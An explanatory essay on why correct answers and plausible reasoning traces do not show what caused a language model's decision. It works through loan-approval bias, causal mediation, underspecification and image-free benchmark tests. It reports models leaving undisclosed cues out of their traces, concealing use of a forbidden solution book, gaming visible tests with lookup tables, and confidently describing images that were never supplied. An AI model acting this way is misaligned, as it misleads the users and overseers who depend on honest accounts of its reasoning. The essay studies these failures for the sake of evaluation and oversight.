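# Why correct answers and plausible reasoning do not show what drove a language model's decision

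## What a reasoning trace is, and what it means for an input to drive an answer

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Before giving its final answer, a model often writes out step-by-step working, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Traces make answers more accurate on hard problems. They also read like an account of how the model reached the answer, and many people use them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 217 based a method or a safety argument on the trace being a true account of the computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

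A trace is a true account of an answer only if it describes what caused the model to give that answer. A model can give the right answer after a sensible trace even when something the trace never mentions decided the answer.

### One token at a time

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take a prompt that Barez and colleagues use as an illustration: find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The program runs once over the whole prompt and puts out a single token. That token goes onto the end of the text, the program runs again over the slightly longer text, and out comes the next token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

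$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the prompt, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds, $\mathcal{M}$ is one run of the model and $\oplus$ means "attach at the end". After enough rounds the text contains the line $c = \sqrt{169} = 13$. A little later it contains $5 + 12 + 13 = 30$, and then the answer. The same loop produces the trace and the answer.

In each round, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to different traces and answers on different runs, which matters to anyone trying to find out what caused an answer.

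Within a single round, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers and do not appear in the written output. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, activations pass only from earlier layers to later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can therefore get back to an early layer only by first becoming a token. A long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace, so the model relies on the trace to solve hard problems. But this guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. The rest can stay in the activations, and a problem that takes few steps may need no written working at all.

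Users of commercial systems may not see the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows users a summary and never the raw trace, according to its documentation page *extended thinking models*. A different model writes that summary, according to another page, *extended thinking*.

### What training pays for

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. What the model learns depends on what is scored. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that its first model, R1-Zero, was scored equally on whether the final answer was correct and whether the working sat between the right pair of markers. DeepSeek-AI deliberately put no constraint on the content of the working. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from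 15.6% to 77.9%.

The traces, however, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. So for the next model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples and another reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek rewarded correctness and readability separately, and neither reward depended on whether the trace named the real causes of the answer.

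For tasks without a checkable answer, developers commonly use a reward model, which stands in for a human judge and scores how good a response looks. It receives only the prompt and the response, with no information about the internal computation that produced the response. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how selecting responses by these scores can improve accuracy while making disclosure less common. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was given algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and was instructed not to use the solutions. When the highest-scoring of 16 sampled responses was kept for each problem, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses admitting to use of the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The model was still using the book, since accuracy was 15 points lower when the book contained an unrelated solution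 instead. The reward model gave correct answers lower scores when they admitted to breaking the instruction.

That set-up encourages concealment by design, since it forbids what helps. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a similar preference with less prompting. They collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, but only one response in each pair admitted that a cue had influenced it. A cue is information in the prompt that can change the answer without being a good reason for it. In 63% to 71% of cases, GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, preferred the response that didn't mention the cue. Some of the prompts contained instructions that might explain this, but on two cues without those instructions, GPT-4o still preferred that response at least 69% of the time.

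One advantage of rewarding only the final answer, Korbak and colleagues note, is that training does not push the trace to look good. The trace may therefore contain things the model's polished answers would not, including an intention to misbehave. But this training does not push the trace to be complete either.

### A loan application, and what counts as influence

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 acts as a loan officer. Two versions of an application from Miguel Garcia had identical financial details and differed only in one sentence about his religious affiliation. The model rejected one version and approved the other. In its trace for the rejection, it treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, while in its trace for the approval, it judged that his general creditworthiness outweighed the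 same ratio. It did not cite religion in either trace.

Two inputs that differ only in the factor under test are a counterfactual pair. Saying that the sentence on religion drove the decision means that changing only that sentence changes the model's answers. This is an old idea in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys theories that treat causes as means of manipulating effects, along with the many difficulties those theories face. Such manipulation is easy with a language model, because anyone can edit the prompt and run it again.

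For a yes-or-no decision, the size of the influence is a difference between two approval rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{approve} \mid x^{+}) - P(\text{approve} \mid x^{-})$$

with $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$ the two versions of the application. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a more general measure that works for any set of answer choices. For a question $\mathbf{x}$ and a factor $C$ with present value $c$, they take every alternative value $c'$ in a set $\mathbb{C}'$ and compute

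$$CE(\mathbf{x}, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid \mathbf{x}_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid \mathbf{x})\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the model's answer, $\mathbf{x}_{c \to c'}$ is the question with only that factor changed, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

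Both formulas compare probabilities, and a single pair of decisions is weak evidence about a probability. Because the model draws its tokens at random, it can approve an application on one run and reject the same application on the next. Taken alone, Garcia's two decisions might differ by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore count flips over many pairs. Suppose that of 1,000 pairs, 90 get an approval only with the first wording and 53 only with the second. Chance alone would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, so the surplus of 37 pairs suggests a real effect of 3.7 percentage points. (They measured an effect of this size for religion over 2,500 synthetic applications.) This count misses a factor that helps some applicants and hurts just as many others, because the flips cancel out. The measure that Matton and colleagues use would detect such a factor, but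 it requires running each question repeatedly.

Their own example is stronger evidence than a single changed answer because they ran the question repeatedly. They asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which of two applicants with different strengths was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

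Several factors can influence a decision in this sense, and an influence can be legitimate. The debt ratio surely influences loan decisions too, and it should. Verbalisation means that the trace cites the factors that influence the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as verbalised when the trace uses it as a reason, but not when the trace merely repeats it from the application. They also count a factor that is described as irrelevant. Verbalisation is therefore weaker than a true report, because a trace that describes religion as irrelevant still verbalises it, even if the decision depends on religion.

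### Right, convincing and true

It is easy to confuse whether the decision on Garcia's application is right, whether the explanation is convincing, and whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached the decision. A reference answer settles the first question and a reader's judgement settles the second, but the third needs evidence about what happens when the inputs or the model's computation change.

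The finances are the same in both versions, so if religion has no bearing on creditworthiness, the same decision is right for both, and the model got only one right. Both decisions came with coherent traces. If the sentence on religion made the difference, both traces left out a cause, including the one given with the right decision.

The field's standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Under the definition in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a convincing explanation is plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds utility, which is whether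 an explanation helps its user do something, such as decide when to rely on the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. Reference answers should play no part either, since an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. They also argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, even though the highlights would misrepresent what mattered to the model.

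The ban on human judgement is a little too strict for reasoning traces, because a reader can sometimes tell from the text alone that a trace is unfaithful. For example, the working may arrive at one number and the next line may use another without explanation. But if a trace has no such inconsistency, as with the loan traces, reading it cannot confirm that it is faithful.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so no such explanation can be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, on a given kind of input.

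### Four conditions

Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into conditions that a trace can meet or fail separately. They require a trace to give a correct, simplified model of the causes that mattered, but not to describe every internal operation.

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If someone changes the line that puts the hypotenuse at 13 cm so that it denies this, and the model still answers 30 cm, the line was idle.
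- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the steps. If the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model answers 32 without mentioning the hint, the displayed steps were not the real reason.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause. If religion tipped Garcia's loan and the trace discusses only debt, the trace is incomplete.
- Soundness: the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, whether logical or legal. A trace that computes a hypotenuse of 16 cm and then adds 13 cm to the other two sides is unsound.

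A trace can pass some of these and fail others. The remarks about debt in Garcia's case may well have affected the decision, which would make them relevant, but the trace would still be incomplete.

Soundness is better judged separately from the first three conditions, because it concerns the quality of the reasoning, while they concern whether the trace accurately describes the model. If a model reasons badly and its trace reports that reasoning accurately, the trace is faithful but unsound. Barez and colleagues grant this and call soundness "not a strict requirement", but a few lines later they describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. These two claims are hard to reconcile.

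### The trace as working state

Removing a reasoning trace often makes a model's answers worse, so the trace has some function even if it does not reliably report the model's reasoning. Levy and colleagues propose that it is stored working state. They illustrate this with a person alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds to what it was on entering the room. In each interval, the person has time to read the board, think, and add one word. The person would write whatever they needed for the next interval, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave most of their thinking off the board, so a visitor who took the board as a record of that thinking would misread it.

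The loop above puts a model in much the same position. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except the text. (Real systems do keep some intermediate numbers to save time, but only numbers that the model could recompute from that text.)

A program can depend on what it has written without the writing explaining its answer. In the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), each term after the first depends on all the earlier ones. A program that computes one term per round, appending each to its input, needs the written 14 to get 42. But the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" doesn't explain how it got 42, because the list doesn't include the rule for combining the terms. Another program could work out two terms per round and write down only every second one. A third could add 10 to every term it wrote, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the 10 again on reading. Its answers would be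 just as good, but the written numbers would not mean what they appeared to mean.

These examples show that a trace could be indispensable and still be incomplete or in a kind of code. They do not show that actual models' traces are in code, and Levy and colleagues go beyond their own argument when they state flatly that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation. Korbak and colleagues suggest instead that models learn from so much human writing that they tend to use words in a trace much as people do, and that people can follow the trace by default. Levy and colleagues leave open whether ordinary language is specially suited to holding a model's state. There is better reason to worry that traces leave things out than that they are in code, because a model carries out many operations in parallel within each round, while a trace is a single sequence of words.

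The loan application stays on the whiteboard throughout. The sentence about religion is still part of $S_k$ in the round that produces "approve" or "reject", so it can influence that word directly, as well as through any effect it has already had on the trace.

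## Why a score and a written explanation cannot identify the cause

An evaluation of a language model usually produces a score, which is the share of answers that were right, and sometimes a pile of reasoning traces. Neither includes a run in which somebody changed one input and held the rest fixed. Without such runs, the same records fit several different causes. The argument goes like this:

1. A factor drove a decision if changing that factor alone would change the decision.
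2. Two models can earn the same score, and even give the same answer to every question in a test, although different factors would change their decisions.
3. Two models can also write the same trace although different factors would change their decisions.
4. So a score and a trace, even taken together, do not settle which factor drove a decision.

The first line restates the definition of causal influence. It needs a repair for cases in which two factors would each have been enough.

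### Two models, one score

A bank has 1,000 old loan files. In each one, the right decision depends only on the debt ratio, the share of the applicant's income that goes on debt payments. The applicants live in two postcodes, East and West. Most people in the East have high ratios and most people in the West have low ones, so a clerk who rejected everyone in the East and approved everyone in the West would get 950 files right.

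Model A uses the debt ratio but misjudges 50 borderline files. Model B uses only the postcode. Both score 95%. Swapping East and West in every file's postcode, with everything else left the same, changes all of model B's decisions but none of model A's. The postcode therefore has total influence on model B and no causal influence on model A, even though their final-answer accuracy is identical.

The bank might discover this only at a new branch. If the postcode matches the right decision in only 600 of 1,000 files there, model B scores 60%, while model A still scores 95%, provided borderline files are no more common.

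An analyst could detect model B from the old files, because all 50 of its errors concern people whose postcode is misleading. But this works only if the two models make different errors. If the 50 borderline files are also the 50 files with misleading postcodes, the models agree on every file, and no analysis of their decisions on those files can separate them, although the swap still can. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a general theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022, that for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine what an intervention would do.

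Two models could give the same output for every possible input and still differ internally. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that matching behaviour does not show matching structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that draws a symmetrical skull. One version represents the symmetry internally, while conventional training usually produces a network with separate pathways for the two sides. This difference matters to anyone who wants to know the mechanism, but editing the inputs is enough to find out which of them drove an answer.

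### Why training does not pick the right one

The name for the bank's problem is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to a whole training pipeline, meaning the model design, the data and the training procedure. Developers normally judge the result by its average error on fresh data from the same source,

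$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y) \sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

where $f$ is the trained model, $P$ is the source of the data and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same low $\mathcal{R}_P$. With a penalty of 1 per error, models A and B both come out at 0.05, and the pipeline has no ground for preferring either.

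D'Amour and colleagues found signs of underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and predictions from health records. Pipelines that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate random choices during training, could produce models with different shortcuts.

They distinguish this from a more familiar failure. Some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignores them scores worse, and training favours the shortcut. In the loan files, the two methods are equally accurate, so the bank could insist on model A without losing accuracy, but it would have to make that a separate requirement.

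D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test, all of which the bank could use. It could score the files with misleading postcodes separately, test the models at another branch, or compare the models' decisions on matched files that differ only in the postcode. Scoring the misleading files separately does not help if the models err on the same 50 files.

This work mostly concerned models trained for a single task, but the same ambiguity arises with language models. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a small Google model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, so copying it would give about 75% accuracy. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy levelled off near that figure while the model increasingly followed wrong guesses. The overall score therefore hardly distinguished calculating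 from copying.

### Two paths from the prompt to the answer

A trace seems to offer a way out, since it gives the evaluator more than a bare decision. Write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer. The prompt can affect the answer in two ways:

$$P \to C \to A \qquad\qquad P \to A$$

A prompt can affect a language model's answer through the written reasoning, or trace, but it can also affect the answer directly, because it is still in the model's input when the model writes the answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) lists the patterns that can result. In one, the instruction produces both the trace and the answer, with no causal link between the two. This pattern is hard to detect from the response unless the trace and the answer visibly conflict. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares such a trace to an explanation of a hidden belief.

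For example, an applicant from the East has had the same job for nine years, and her debt ratio is 38%, just under the bank's limit of 40%. The model writes that debt takes 38% of her income, that this leaves almost no margin, and that it rejects the application. At least three different causes could have led the model to write exactly this.

The model may have been undecided until it wrote the remark about the margin, which then led it to reject her. The postcode may instead have fixed the rejection before the model wrote its first word, and the remark only justified it afterwards. Or the postcode may only have made the model begin with her debts, and it would have approved her if it had begun with her nine years of steady work. In that case, the written reasoning did lead to the rejection, but the postcode determined which reasoning the model wrote.

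Edits to the prompt and the trace can tell these histories apart:

| What happened | Replace the trace, keep the postcode | Swap the postcode, keep the trace | Swap the postcode, let the model write a new trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace carried the decision | Answer changes | No change | No change |
| The postcode fixed the answer first | No change | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| The postcode steered the trace | Answer changes | No change | Answer changes |

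No single column separates all three. It takes the last one and either of the others.

Real traces can be about as hard to tell apart as these. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared traces from seven open models that either solved mathematics problems or justified a correct answer supplied in advance. It kept only correct solutions, so both kinds of trace reached the same answer. For five of the models, surface features of the text separated the two kinds little better than chance. For the other two, those features gave partial clues. The paper measured only some features of the text, so a cleverer reader might do better.

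Checking whether the steps are correct doesn't identify the cause either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that, in chains with one intermediate step, a model can produce the right step and the right result without having used the step. The paper's stronger definition of faithfulness requires altering the step so that it no longer follows from the problem, then checking whether the result follows from the altered step. *SIFT* (2026) treats true faithfulness as something that can't be observed directly and can only be approximated, for example by planting a decisive cue that the trace leaves out.

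### Measuring the two paths

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, put numbers on the two paths with causal mediation analysis, which *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) had already applied to traces. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $c$ its trace, and let $x_h$ be the prompt with a hint added and $c_h$ the trace the model then writes. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer,

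$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}_x[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{mediated effect} = \mathbb{E}_x[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

Suppose a West applicant has a 10% chance of rejection. If we change the postcode to East but keep the original trace, the chance rises to 15%. If we instead keep the West postcode but use the trace the model wrote for the East version, the chance rises to 70%. The postcode's direct effect is 5 percentage points, and its effect mediated by the trace is 60.

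Zaman and Srivastava applied this to traces that apparently did not mention the hint, which was an answer suggested by a Stanford professor. The mediated effect was distinguishable from zero in all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions. It exceeded the direct effect on two of the sets in Llama 3 8B, while the direct effect was larger on two in Gemma 3 4B. So a hint can influence a trace without appearing in it. However, the judge model that looked for mentions of the hint had a recall of only 31%, so some of these traces probably did mention it.

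They regard such a trace as incomplete rather than unfaithful, and they consider incompleteness the lesser fault. That may be a fair judgment of the model, but it doesn't help the applicant in the East, who could not learn from the trace that her postcode mattered.

The two paths are also harder to separate than the arrows suggest. A researcher can block the answer from drawing directly on the prompt. But the model used the prompt when it computed its activations for the words of the trace, so those activations may still encode the postcode, even at a word like "margin". *CASE* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own blocking method. Deleting the prompt and having the model answer from the text of the trace alone avoids the leak, but it gives the model an unusual input.

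An evaluator also cannot test each causal link separately and combine the results. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a postcode can change the reasoning trace, and the trace can affect the answer, without the postcode making any difference to the answer.

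### Sufficiency and necessity

A trace can lead neatly to a conclusion without having produced it. Jia and colleagues call a trace sufficient if someone who has only the trace could work out the model's answer. Formally, the entropy of the answer given the trace, $H(A \mid C)$, is low. They call a trace necessary if the model uses it, so that changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can be enough to predict a model's decision even if the model didn't need it to reach that decision. If the postcode fixed the rejection in advance, anyone could still predict "reject" from the trace's remark about the thin margin. But the model would have rejected the applicant whatever the trace said.

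A trace can also be necessary for a decision without being sufficient to determine it. Suppose the bank's limit is 40% for some loans and 35% for others, and the limit appears only in the prompt. In the trace, the model calculates that debt takes 38% of income and stops there. On a loan with the 40% limit, changing the 38 to 48 turns an approval into a rejection, so the model uses the trace. But a reader without the prompt cannot tell whether the loan was approved. If the two limits are equally common, the reader has one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss.

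Reading can establish sufficiency. Necessity takes an experiment.

Jia and colleagues add a third requirement, completeness, by which they mean that the prompt gives no further information about the answer to someone who has the trace: $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. They call the three properties logically independent. For sufficiency and necessity that is right, but completeness as they write it follows from sufficiency, because

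$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \le H(A \mid C)$$

A trace that fully determines the answer counts as complete even if the model took the answer straight from the postcode in the prompt. Some measurements avoid this problem by blocking the model's direct access to the prompt when it answers, which is also an intervention.

The steered trace is an even harder case because it meets all three conditions. It determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing it changes the answer. But it never mentions the postcode, so it would fail the condition that Barez and colleagues call completeness, which requires disclosing every critical cause.

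### When either factor would have been enough

A third model rejects anyone whose debt ratio is above 40% and also anyone from the East. It rejects an applicant from the East with a ratio of 55%. It would still reject the applicant if we changed only the ratio, to 20%, or only the region, to the West. If we judged only by changing one factor at a time, we would conclude that neither drove the decision, although nothing else in the file counted against the applicant.

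Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Mueller also uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. In a related kind of case, called preemption, one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins, one of whom holds fire on seeing the other shoot. The philosopher David Lewis explained that case by pointing to an intermediate event, the bullet in mid-flight, which links only the assassin who fired to the death. He thought cases with simultaneous causes had no clear answer.

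A model that checked the postcode first, and looked at the debt ratio only for people in the West, would be a case of preemption. It would make the same decisions as the third model on every possible file, so telling them apart requires looking inside the computation for the steps that led to each decision.

An evaluator who cares only about inputs needs less. Changing both factors at once turns the rejection into an approval, which shows that together they mattered. Mueller also recommends starting from an approval. If only the postcode is changed for an approved West applicant with a ratio of 20%, the applicant is rejected, which shows that the East postcode is enough by itself. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 versions of a single file, so in practice researchers have to search selectively.

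It is uncertain how often this happens in language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large one, although researchers had found preemption, where some internal components take over when others are disabled. He thought causes more often add up, each making a measurable contribution. This is a good reason to compare probabilities instead of counting flipped decisions. A drop in the chance of rejection from 99% to 93% flips almost no decisions, but it is detectable over enough runs.

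Redundancy is a particular problem for tests that edit a trace. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model may have memorised that 12 × 12 = 144 and also be able to calculate the square root of 144, so deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its trace leaves the answer at 12. The same thing can happen across a whole trace. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that writing a trace raised Kimi K2.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 94 percentage points, while individual steps were necessary only 1% of the time. Removing one step at a time would make almost every step look unnecessary, even though the model needed the trace as a whole.

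### Would a broader test settle it?

The objection that the bank had a poor test set is partly right. If the bank added 900 files in which the postcode predicts the wrong answer, model B's score would fall to 50%.

But somebody had to suspect the postcode first, and the next shortcut might be a first name or a turn of phrase. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and 1,000 files cover at most a thousandth of them. Collecting more files in the same way doesn't solve this. *Competency Problems* (2021) shows that if data collection has any bias, statistically significant spurious correlations become more likely as the dataset grows.

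Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, explain why careful balancing also has problems. In a dataset of four short reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still label every review correctly by memorising the word pairs, but it will then label "not very good" as positive. If the pairs are balanced as well, the model has nothing left to learn, because the meaning was in the pairs. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing would avoid both problems.

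They write mainly about training data and accept that balancing it removes some shortcuts. A loan test is also easier to build than a language test, because the right rule is short and known. Even so, a broad test measures average performance, so a model that scores 99% on it may still have turned down this applicant because of her postcode.

### Does the cause matter if people can check the product?

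Another objection is that the cause does not matter, even if a score and a written explanation cannot identify it. This is true for formal proofs. In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs that passed a proof checker, a program that tests every step against fixed logical rules. Such a proof is equally valid whether the model got there by insight, by memory or from a hint in the prompt, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

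A score is weaker evidence when the check is less complete. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. The pass rate on those tests approached 100%, but on hidden tests it stalled at around 32%. Many of the "repairs" were lookup tables that listed the expected outputs. Programs can be checked, but the visible tests covered only a sample of each program's behaviour.

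Barez and colleagues discuss a medical model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it from the textbook. The explanation may help a doctor verify the diagnosis, however the model reached it. But they argue that it may also lead the doctor to trust the model too much and hide systematic errors. These risks depend largely on whether the doctor does verify the diagnosis.

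There is often no comparable test for a judgement about a person. A bank that lends money learns only years later whether the borrower repaid, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have. The bank can compare the decisions with its own rule on debt ratios, but both models scored 95% on that comparison.

A matching decision would not be enough. Model A and model B both reject an East applicant with a debt ratio of 55%, which is correct under the bank's rule. She still has a fair complaint against model B, because it would have rejected her at 20% too. Her objection is to how the model treats people like her, which depends on what it would have done if her file had been different. She also needs the real reason to act on it. If she reads in the trace that her debts were too high, she may spend two years paying them off and apply again, and model B will reject her again.

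## Experiments that change or remove part of the question

A researcher who suspects a shortcut can write questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right because it can handle the passive, or just because every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. Swapping the two people in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which does not imply "The actor paid the judge", even though it still contains every word of it.

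The overlap rule usually works. In MNLI, a standard training set, it gave the right label in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gave the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, which was then state of the art. All four scored well on MNLI's own test questions, and on the new pairs they were almost always right where the rule was right. Where the rule was wrong, they mostly scored under 10%, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

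The last comparison matters most because a model that merely found these sentences difficult would have scored near 50%. A score near zero means that the model gave the answer the shortcut predicts almost every time.

Identifying exactly which rule a model followed is harder. The sentence "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not imply that the doctor resigned or that the lawyer danced. BERT rejected the first kind of conclusion 49% of the time and the second kind 0% of the time. A simple overlap rule would have accepted both kinds, so BERT was doing something more complicated. McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the models' behaviour was consistent with the suspected rules. They could say more about one of the four models because its design gave it no information about word order, but they knew that before running any test.

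### Questions about pictures that nobody supplied

Another way to test whether an input affects a model's answer is to delete it. Many models accept images along with text, and developers measure their visual ability with benchmark questions about pictures. If a model needs the picture to answer, its score should fall sharply when the picture is missing.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, first tested what models do when asked about a picture that isn't attached. They wrote 200 such questions in 20 categories, from X-rays to licence plates. On average, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered without mentioning the missing picture or expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a radiology report describing clear lungs and a heart of normal size. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5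 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with textbook details. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number BYR 3342.

(The 60% includes some answers that describe nothing. The judge model, GPT-5, checked only whether a response admitted to a missing image or to uncertainty, so a bare confident answer counted too.)

They then ran four models on six published benchmarks with the images or video removed and the prompts unchanged. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro. On average each kept 70–80% of the accuracy it had with the images. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the paper gives enough detail to work out both scores:

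| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, without / with images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |

The MMMU-Pro result is striking because the people who built that benchmark had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

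The 70–80% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Asadi and colleagues divide the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them, and do not subtract what blind guessing would earn. One of their six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% there with the images and tossed a coin without them would "retain" 67% of its accuracy while knowing nothing. A fairer ratio removes the guessing rate $g$ from both scores:

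$$\frac{a_{\text{without}} - g}{a_{\text{with}} - g}$$

MMMU-Pro's questions have four options, so $g$ is 25%. After correcting for guessing, GPT-5.1 keeps 45% of its above-chance accuracy, which is lower than the 63% given by the simple ratio but still high for a test of vision.

Asadi and colleagues also state that in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added, but this is not true of their own results for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. So the newer of the two Gemini models got more than half of its score on these benchmarks from the images.

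### What the missing picture does and does not reveal

Deleting the image shows how much of its score a model can get from the text alone. It does not show that the model ignores the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly do not claim this. A model that answers a question correctly both with and without the image may have used only the text both times. It may also have used the image when it was there and the text when it wasn't, like the loan model for which either the debt ratio or the postcode was enough. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to swap in an image that makes a different answer correct and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

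The same problem affects the paper's method for repairing benchmarks, which drops every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions on each of three benchmarks. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. But the dropped questions include some that models guessed correctly by luck and some that they could also have answered from the image. The low scores on the remaining questions therefore don't show the models' true visual ability, and Asadi and colleagues recommend using them only to compare those models.

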